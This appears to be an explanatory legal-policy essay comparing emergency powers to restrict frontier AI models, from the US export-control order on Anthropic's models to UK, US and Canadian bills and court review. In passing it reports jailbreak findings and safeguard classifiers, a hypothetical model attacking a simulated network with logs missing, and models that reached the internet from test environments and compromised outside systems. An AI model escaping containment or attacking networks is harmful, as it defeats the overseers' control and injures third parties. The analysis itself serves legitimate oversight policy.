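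The government did have some grounds for concern. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An intelligence service would want that ability, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis. The dispute was therefore more about how well the safeguards worked than about whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US government and AISI, had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

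The government may also have had better evidence than the Amazon report. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

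Despite that division of labour, Lutnick could properly rely on CAISI's findings if somebody explained them to him, because he signed the letter and is in charge of both bodies. In the police cases, an officer could rely on a briefing but not on merely being told that a superior had good information. We can't tell from Kessler's answers whether Lutnick received a briefing or only an assurance.

The public record does not include the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, its date or its findings about either model. Officials have not publicly explained what made the risk unacceptable, or why Fable 5 needed an immediate order when weaker models could do what the Amazon report described. They may have good reasons to keep some of this information secret, but without it outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was sound or hasty.

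### Why the controls ended

Lutnick attributed the reversal to a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. At least two things had changed since 12 June, as the word "now" implies.

First, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Second, the company had promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work.

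A third possibility is that the risk had been small from the start and the government came to realise it. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with the idea that the old safeguards left an unacceptable risk.

These explanations have different implications for a future order. A company that must repair a fault can work out what to do, but one that must offer concessions until officials are satisfied cannot. The reported letter included no conditions for ending the restriction, so Anthropic had to find them out by negotiating. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, even the letter of 26 June did little to answer the deeper questions.

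Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first and low on the second. A regulator could use such a scale to explain an order, but it should not leave the scoring to the model's developer.

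### The British bill and a skill that is "approaching" danger

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would give ministers emergency powers designed for AI. ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted the bill, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without the government's support. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and that the government called it the wrong approach (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

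The details below come from ControlAI's own draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill's main definition, as quoted by Mondaq, matches the draft almost word for word, but other clauses may have changed before Sobel introduced the bill.

The draft would ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A regulator could not wait for proof that a model had reached that point, so the draft also regulates four "precursor skills": attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A model has one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction.

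The Home Secretary would have three main powers over a developer. Under clause 25, inspectors could enter business premises, read records and test the model if there were "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit certain offences. These include recklessly risking the development of superintelligence and intentionally working to automate AI research. Inspectors could also visit some regulated firms without any suspicion. It is unclear whether those firms include ordinary AI developers, because the draft refers to "monitoring obligations" under a clause that mostly imposes precautions.

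Clause 26 would let the Home Secretary order a company to stop an activity if she reasonably believed that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Reasonable belief is a higher standard than suspicion, in keeping with the usual pattern of requiring stronger grounds to stop an activity than to investigate it.

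Clause 29, the emergency power, applies even if the company has obeyed every rule. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that an order is necessary to reduce the risk. She could then restrict the model for up to six months and renew the order for up to six months at a time.

The words "is approaching" greatly widen this power. "Reasonably believes" already lets the minister act without proof, and "is approaching" lets her act before the model is dangerous. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete an attack on a corporate network in half of its attempts. A minister with reasonable grounds to believe that a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten could say that it is approaching that level. If each generation of models is better than the last, almost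 every new frontier model is approaching some dangerous level. The draft doesn't specify the level or how close to it a model must be, so the main limit on the power would have to be the requirement that the order be necessary.

There is a sensible reason for the wording, since a law that applied only after a model became dangerous would come too late if the model could do serious harm on its first day. Parliament could keep the early trigger but narrow it, for example by requiring test results that show how close the particular model is to being dangerous. The draft already goes some way towards this by letting ministers make regulations that specify which tests and scores count as evidence of a material improvement in a skill, though not as conclusive evidence.

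The safeguards on clause 29 are fairly good as drafted. The minister must state the evidence in the order and consider how severe and imminent the risk is, the effect on lawful work, and whether a milder measure would be enough. To renew the order, she must review the case and give Parliament her reasons. But the draft provides for no appeal or prior approval by a judge, so a company would have to rely on the ordinary courts.

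Oddly, the less urgent power, in clause 26, has fewer limits. A suspension notice must state its grounds, but it has no maximum length, and the minister never has to report to Parliament on it. She must believe that the company has broken the law or is likely to. Clause 14 makes it an offence to work on automating AI research, so that test might not be hard to meet for a company whose models plan and run experiments without approval at each stage. A minister who disliked the six-month limit could then use clause 26 instead.

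### The FRONTIER Act's two-stage order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on federal oversight of frontier developers, describes in much more detail how an order begins and ends. This account follows the July text (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan's later proposal to let states keep laws that are more protective concerns a different part of the bill.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does, and calls the risk "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away, so a model that might help somebody build a weapon in three years could qualify today. If legislators want to confine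 the power to emergencies, they should require the harm itself to be imminent.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The bill does not define this phrase or specify what evidence it requires. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue a second one against the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

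The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the company could see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase either. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government contracts, uses it as the standard for suspending contractors and defines it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that meaning, the government would have to meet a standard close to the Canadian one for belief and would not need to show that the risk was more likely than not.

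A company could shorten the provisional order's maximum length by up to seven days if it asked for a hearing quickly. The order ends seven days after the decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. If the company applied on the first day after receiving the order, it would have a decision by day 31, and the order would expire by day 38 unless a final order had replaced it. Applying on day eight or later would not shorten the maximum.

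A final order would last up to 90 days and require a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time, which would help prevent a series of temporary orders from becoming an unexamined ban. Every order would also have to state what would end it and describe any repair that would be enough, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

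The hearing would have limited independence, because the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether the evidence supported it, or would appoint the officer who conducted the hearing. Except for certain constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had been issued. An episode as short as the one in June could therefore end without ordinary review by a judge.

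The bill also gives the Secretary a reason not to set standards in advance. The Secretary would have to attach a technical assessment to the final order, using the department's methods for assessing this kind of risk, only if the department had already published them. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that developers would have an incentive not to look, and the bill would give the government the same incentive. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring the department to publish its methods by a fixed date.

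The sponsors wanted to stop officials from using other laws to improvise restrictions. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 8 as the exclusive means for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. But the rule covers only actions based largely on an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's letter was based on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could write the same letter and argue that section 8 does not apply. A company would argue that the two risks overlap, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons, and a court would have to decide.

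### Canada's earlier bill and a comparison

Canada had already proposed a simpler power in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 of 2022. The act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" AI system, or stop making it available, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use gave rise to a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

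Under the Canadian bill, the minister needed reasonable grounds to believe both to demand records and to stop a system, but stopping a system required belief in something much more serious than the possibility that it *could* result in harm or biased output, which was enough to demand records. This has much the same effect as the British pattern, which requires suspicion for inspections and belief for restrictions. The Canadian bill also applied "imminent" to "harm", whereas the FRONTIER Act applies it to "risk".

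| Power | Trigger | Standard | Who decides | Duration | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence | "Unacceptable risk"; no stated strength of evidence | Commerce Department | Until withdrawn | The company may apply for a licence |
| UK draft, inspection (clause 25) | Certain offences, such as recklessly risking superintelligence | Reasonable grounds to suspect; none for some regulated firms | Home Secretary | Not stated | Limits on what officials may disclose about their tests |
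| UK draft, suspension (clause 26) | A breach, plus a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Reasonable belief | Home Secretary | As the notice specifies, with no maximum | Written grounds |
| UK draft, emergency direction (clause 29) | A listed skill at, or approaching, a dangerous level | Reasonable belief | Home Secretary | 6 months, renewable | Written evidence; reasons to Parliament on renewal |
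| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination; "adequate evidence" if there is a hearing | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days at most | A hearing inside the department |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding with its factual basis | Secretary of Commerce | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Review by a court |
| Canada's lapsed bill | Serious risk of imminent harm from a high-impact system | Reasonable grounds to believe | Minister | No limit stated | The standard itself |

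All of these powers belong to a minister or a government department. AEGIS, Anthropic's draft legislation, would instead require the government to get a court order. That fits Anthropic's statement of 12 June, in which the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### An auditor's warning, missing logs and a denial

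Suppose an independent auditor with a good record spends a month at a very large AI company. She reports that she watched an unreleased model break into a simulated corporate network twice, apparently without help. The logs for those two days are missing. The company says an engineer gave the model a password, that the model cannot carry out the attack alone, and that a routine clean-up deleted the logs.

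By analogy with the police cases, this evidence easily supports reasonable suspicion, because a named, credible witness saw specific events involving this model. It may also support reasonable belief, but the company's explanation is plausible and would change the meaning of what she saw. The missing logs strengthen the case against the company somewhat if it deleted them after she raised her concern, but very little if it deletes all logs on the same schedule.

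The export-control power would be the fastest to use but the worst suited to this case. Commerce could send a letter that evening and, if its reading of the law is right, stop the company's foreign employees from using the model internally. But the auditor has said nothing about China, Russia or any intelligence service. To use the power in good faith, the department would need a reason to think the model might reach one of them, such as weak protection against theft of the weights, though it could probably send the letter without disclosing that reason.

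Under the British draft, the Home Secretary would first have to connect the auditor's report to an offence, because having a capable model is not a crime. This would be fairly easy, because the draft counts work designed to improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, and it presumes a substantial risk if the company's work has led to a material improvement. An inspection would therefore probably be lawful, and it would be the most useful step because inspectors could rerun the attack without the password and without letting the company watch. A preservation notice could stop any further deletion that day, and to issue one the Home Secretary would only have to reasonably consider the information relevant.

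The Home Secretary might also have grounds for an emergency direction if the model only has to be "approaching" the dangerous level. The password would then matter less, because a model that can complete a whole attack after one piece of human help is arguably close to that level. She would still have to explain why an inspection was not enough, which would be difficult if the model is unreleased and well guarded.

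The FRONTIER Act includes a process for warnings of this kind. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier. If the verifier determined that a model's safeguards were inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The auditor in this example has not made that determination. She has seen an attack on a simulated network, which falls far short of showing that a billion-dollar loss is likely. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the bill would create, could require a further assessment to reproduce her findings, which would be the sensible first step.

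If the Secretary issued a provisional order anyway, the missing logs could weaken the government's case at the hearing. The government would have to show adequate evidence without the best record of what happened, and the company would deny the attack. The auditor's testimony might establish the model's ability but not the catastrophic risk. Putting the burden on the government is fair when both sides have access to the evidence, but when one side controls it, the law also needs a rule on lost records, such as letting the Secretary draw an adverse inference if the company cannot explain the gap. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the materials behind each verifier's report for five years, but that duty might not cover logs that disappeared before the report.

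On these facts, the Canadian minister could have demanded the records if the model counted as a high-impact system, because the auditor's account supports a belief that the model could cause harm. An order to stop would have been harder to justify, because an unreleased model that attacks a simulation does not obviously pose a serious risk of imminent harm. It might pose one if staff had connected it to the internet.

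If the regulator had to apply to a court first, the judge would want to question the auditor and ask the company why the logs were gone. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be a day or two. That delay would matter little here because the company has not released the model. The judge might well grant a narrow order that kept the model off the internet and preserved the remaining logs while someone repeated the test.

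### Speed and executive discretion

Clause 29 of ControlAI's British draft requires no breach of the law and no prior hearing, so that the power can be used quickly. A model can do damage before anyone finishes investigating it, and even the test stage may be too late to act. Besides the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, Mondaq describes how some of Anthropic's own models reached the internet from test environments and compromised the systems of three organisations. A power that applied only at release would miss such cases. Both the British draft and the FRONTIER Act cover work inside the company.

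Speed matters most when a company is about to publish a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in an evening, as Anthropic did. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, even if ordered to. A restriction imposed the day before publication may therefore be far more useful than a better-reasoned one a week later. Regulators also generally need less certainty for a temporary order than for a ban, because a mistaken temporary order does less harm.

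Kessler defended the speed of the June order at his hearing. Under the usual rules, the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. He also warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore President Trump's executive order of 2 June. That executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release.

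Kessler's remark is also a good argument against leaving the power so open, because a scheme is hardly voluntary if officials can switch off the product of a company that stays out. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, though Axios reports that it called the government's reviews unsustainable. Once a government has used a vague power, it may be able to get what it wants just by asking, without having to state its grounds.

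Members of Congress raised the same concern. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, called the June order a significant new application of export controls that raised important questions for the wider industry. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for all. Pramila Jayapal criticised the enforcement as ad hoc. In response to calls for clearer rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

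Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was too little evidence to recall a model. No developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound. If nearly every model meets the standard for a recall, officials can choose which company to stop. Tech Policy Press described the June episode as the "latest dispute" between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Nothing public shows that the order was a pretext, but an official who wanted to punish a company could have written the same letter.

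The order also affected more people than its wording suggested. It was written to restrict foreigners, but because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, it removed a product that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An official might have learned of this problem by consulting the company for an hour. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's opportunity to be heard would usually bring out such facts before an order took effect, and the Secretary could limit the order to particular users or uses.

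A statute could let the Secretary restrict a model at once on reasonable grounds to believe it has crossed a capability threshold, provided that the Secretary states those grounds and the main facts in writing and a judge confirms the order within a week. Neither side's argument rules out this middle course between letting a minister act alone for six weeks and requiring a judge to approve every restriction first. The law of arrest makes a similar compromise, since the police may act on a low standard but must soon bring the suspect before a court. Had such a statute applied in June, the government would have had to put its verbal evidence in writing by the following Friday, and Anthropic could have answered it with the results from Claude Haiku 4.5.

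## Whether a decision on partial information stands up in court

A court reviewing a restriction on a model normally decides whether the regulator was entitled to act on the evidence it had, not whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. Judges ask whether that evidence met the test in the statute, whether the regulator looked for other evidence it could easily have obtained, whether its reasons connect the evidence to the conclusion, and whether the restriction went further than necessary. A regulator that has seen only part of the evidence can satisfy a court on all four points, provided judges can check its grounds for themselves.

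### A minister's belief and a minister's grounds

In Liversidge v Anderson (1942), Britain's law lords declined to review whether a minister had reasonable grounds for detaining a man without trial. The Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, had detained Robert Liversidge in 1940 under a wartime regulation that required "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile associations. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked for the grounds. Four of the five law lords ruled against him, holding that the minister only had to believe honestly that he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that a minister who thinks he has reasonable cause does not necessarily have it, just as a man who thinks he has a broken ankle does not necessarily have one. He accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive".

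His view prevailed in the Rossminster case (1980), which arose when tax officers raided homes and offices and took documents. The statute let them seize anything they had reasonable cause to believe might be evidence of tax fraud. Lord Diplock said that the majority in Liversidge had been wrong, though perhaps excusably in wartime, and that the grounds must exist in fact. The tax officers still won, because the law lords accepted that they could keep their grounds to themselves while the criminal investigation continued. Rossminster could sue for damages later.

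Under ControlAI's British draft, the Home Secretary could restrict a model if she "reasonably believes" that it is approaching a dangerous level. If Liversidge were still good law, her word would be enough. After Rossminster, a court would want to know what test results or testimony she had, although it might have to wait to see some of them. The "unacceptable risk" standard in the American export rules gives judges much less to check.

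### Who decides what the threshold means

Suppose a statute covers models that "can" carry out a network attack, and a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The number of successes is a question of fact, but whether three are enough to show that the model "can" carry out an attack is a question of law. In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must answer such questions of law themselves. Until then, they had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact, and Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. If an AI law told the regulator to define "can" by rule, in terms of success rates and token budgets, the regulator's definition would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

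No court appears to have ruled yet on a finding that a model crossed a capability threshold. The closest cases came from a contract dispute. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

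Anthropic won *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The statute in that case covered only the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. Anthropic lost *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit, under a broader statute that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or act to "otherwise manipulate" it. Two of the three judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the majority accepted Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute as reasonable.

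Much of the difference between the two results therefore comes from a few words in the definitions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that the majority's definition turns any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions on its product into a certain risk. CCIA, a trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but the objection is strong. If a definition covers what nearly every software company does, the government will always have enough evidence, however high the standard of proof. A capability threshold that covered any model able to "assist" with hacking would have the same defect.

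The second ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

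### Evidence that the regulator could have asked for

The English duty to make inquiries comes from a dispute over grammar schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside dropped its predecessor's plan to make all local schools comprehensive, a few months before the school year began. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with the plan. He could do this only if satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably, meaning in a way that no sensible council would. In the Tameside case (1977), the House of Lords held that he did not have enough material to conclude that. Lawyers still use Lord Diplock's version of the test, which requires the minister to ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

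The duty to inquire is fairly light. In the Plantagenet Alliance case (2014), about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that officials decide how much to inquire, and that a court intervenes only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. An AI regulator would not have to commission a month of testing before each decision. But a regulator that received the tester's letter and never asked the company for its logs would probably breach the duty, because asking takes so little effort.

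American law is similar, and FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021) is probably the most useful precedent for a regulator with little data. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in a local market. A lower court rejected the change because the agency had so little evidence about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It found that the agency had repeatedly asked the public for data, received very little, acknowledged the gaps and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. It also held that the general statute on agency procedure did not require the agency to carry out its own study.

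An AI regulator would be in a better position than the FCC if a developer ignored its request for test logs, because the developer would be withholding evidence that exists, whereas perhaps nobody had good data on media ownership. A court is unlikely to sympathise with a company that complains about gaps it could have filled. But Prometheus does not help a regulator that never asked for the evidence.

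The California case shows how a government can misjudge the facts when it doesn't ask the company about them. The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum. Its main fear was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before deploying it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's fear a "core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could readily have dispelled if anybody had told it about the concern.

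A court may uphold a decision despite a mistake of this kind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation even though the government had abandoned the same claim. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, and that Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests. A regulator's decision can therefore stand when one of several independent reasons for it fails.

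### Predictions about a new technology

Judges usually know less about AI than the regulator does, and courts tend to defer to technical agencies. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, when licensing power stations, that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment, although no such storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, saying that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". But the commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and had offset the optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in its estimates.

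In the California case, the government argued in very similar words that predictions about supply chain risk fall within the department's special expertise. Judge Lin replied that even maximum deference could not help the government, because it had no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. The government's lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Boston 25 News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This is true of every frontier model, so it gives no reason to single out Claude. The argument resembles the generalised suspicion that Canadian courts refuse to accept from the police.

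The Benzene case (1980) shows the other limit of deference. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, and the agency assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion, for four justices, held that OSHA first had to find that exposure at the old level more likely than not posed a significant risk. This finding did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

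These two cases are compatible. The nuclear regulator made a prediction and explained it, while OSHA relied on a general assumption instead of making the finding its statute required. An AI regulator that wrote "any model of this size may be dangerous" would be making OSHA's mistake. If it instead estimated the model's success rate from a handful of attempts and explained the margin of error, its position would be much closer to the nuclear regulator's. Congress could also exempt the AI regulator from the hardest part of the Benzene test by writing "reasonable grounds to believe" into the statute, since the four justices were interpreting a law without those words.

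EU courts make a similar distinction in cases about precaution. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to livestock to speed growth, for fear that bacteria resistant to it would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), the court still upheld it. Authorities may act before science has fully established a risk if the available data adequately support it, but they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They may also reject their experts' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. A company's bare statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability would probably count as hypothetical, while the specific results behind OpenAI's August announcement about Astra would not.

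Courts check how authorities use evidence more strictly in merger cases, because the European Commission has to predict what a merged company will do. Tetra Laval, which dominated drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal because it expected Tetra to use its power over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines. In Commission v Tetra Laval (2005), the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that this prediction lacked sufficient support. Judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it can support the conclusion. The evidence has to be stronger when the prediction depends on a longer chain of cause and effect.

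This check would matter for the model in the earlier example, trained with slightly less compute than the EU threshold. If the Commission designated it based on public benchmark scores and ignored signs that the benchmark answers had leaked, its evidence would be incomplete even though the scores were accurate.

In Commission v CK Telecoms (2023), the Court of Justice held that the Commission only had to show that a merger was more likely than not to harm competition. The Commission had blocked the mobile network Three from buying its rival O2, and a lower court had required it to show a "strong probability" of harm. The ruling applies to mergers, so it does not settle what the AI Act requires, but it supports the view that the Commission must find it more likely than not that a model meets the criteria for designation. It also suggests that judges would not demand more than that.

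### Reasons that come too late

American courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. In the California case, an official wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The same official emailed Anthropic the day after the designation became final to say that the two sides were very close to a deal. During the lawsuit, the government's reasons changed from the danger that Anthropic would interfere with a deployed model to the danger that it would supply a poisoned new one. Judge Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

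The judge also found it hard to believe that the government feared sabotage while discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* connects this with the June export controls on the same model. A regulator's other dealings with a company can become evidence about its reasons. If an agency orders a developer to stop using a model internally but keeps using the model itself, it should expect to be asked why.

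The D.C. Circuit looked at much the same events and found no retaliation. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. CCIA reports that the court also gave the department extra deference because the case involved national security. The two courts applied different statutes, but their disagreement about retaliation was over the facts. A developer in a similar case would find it hard to predict which view a court would take.

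### Milder measures and earlier hearings

Both supply chain statutes required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Judge Lin found only boilerplate and no sign that anyone had considered an alternative, such as ending the contract in the ordinary way. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. That argument would be weaker in the tester's case, because a regulator could keep an unreleased model off the internet with one simple order.

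British judges also ask why the government chose one target. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013. It ruled that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond first, and had not justified singling it out when any Iranian bank might have been used in the same way. Anthropic could have argued in a British court that Fable 5 was also singled out without justification, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had reported.

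In the United States, the timing of a hearing depends on three factors from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976): how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far a hearing would reduce that chance, and how much the delay and expense would burden the public. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing could come after the benefits stopped, because the decision rested mostly on medical documents, he could reply in writing beforehand, and he would receive back payments if he won.

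The hypothetical suspension described earlier shows how the factors might apply to a model. It assumes that a mistaken suspension costs $4 billion, that a justified one avoids a net loss of $16 billion, that both amounts are spread evenly over 180 days, and that the probability of a crossing is 25 percent. Holding the hearing first would delay the order by a week, exposing the public to an expected $156 million of harm while saving an expected $117 million of needless restriction. Issuing the order before the hearing is therefore better by about $39 million.

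A small change in the assumptions reverses the answer. Suppose that announcing the order does the developer of a harmless model a further $1 billion of damage that no later ruling can repair, and that a hearing would clear one harmless model in ten. Holding the hearing first then saves another 0.75 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $75 million, and becomes the better choice. But if the company is about to publish the model's weights, most of the $16 billion may depend on that one week, and the order has to come first.

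The two Anthropic rulings also split on this question. Judge Lin held that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, because the government had not shown any urgency. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards were enough. The statute before the D.C. Circuit expressly allows the government to delay notice for an "urgent national security interest". A legislature that wants a regulator to act before hearing the company should include a similar clause and require the regulator to explain the urgency in writing.

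Temporary relief from a court may matter more than the final ruling. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same in its case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. Anthropic filed the D.C. Circuit case on 9 March and lost it on 25 September, long after a 90-day order against a model would have expired.

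### Answering evidence that the company cannot see

A regulator may base its decision on a classified test or a source whose name it has promised to protect. The developer then has to answer a case it cannot read. If the test was flawed because an engineer had supplied a password, the developer may be the only party that could point this out, but it would not know about the flaw.

American courts dealt with this problem twice in August 2026, in cases about the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a maker of laser sensors that had sued over its inclusion on the list (Garcia, 2026). According to Judge Lin, the ruling normally requires the government to notify the company first, disclose the unclassified material it intends to use, and let the company reply at least in writing. The government can skip these steps only if it shows a particular need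 for urgency. The court still left Hesai on the list (Clough, 2026, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*).

The second case involved the drone maker DJI. The Pentagon's report contained a section on how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but the public version blacked out everything below the heading. *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the trial judge upheld the finding that DJI contributes to that industry without reading the classified version, relying on the government's court filings and other parts of the report. The appeals court sent the case back so that he could read it, and left him to decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it. Secret evidence can therefore support a decision in the United States, but a judge has to read it.

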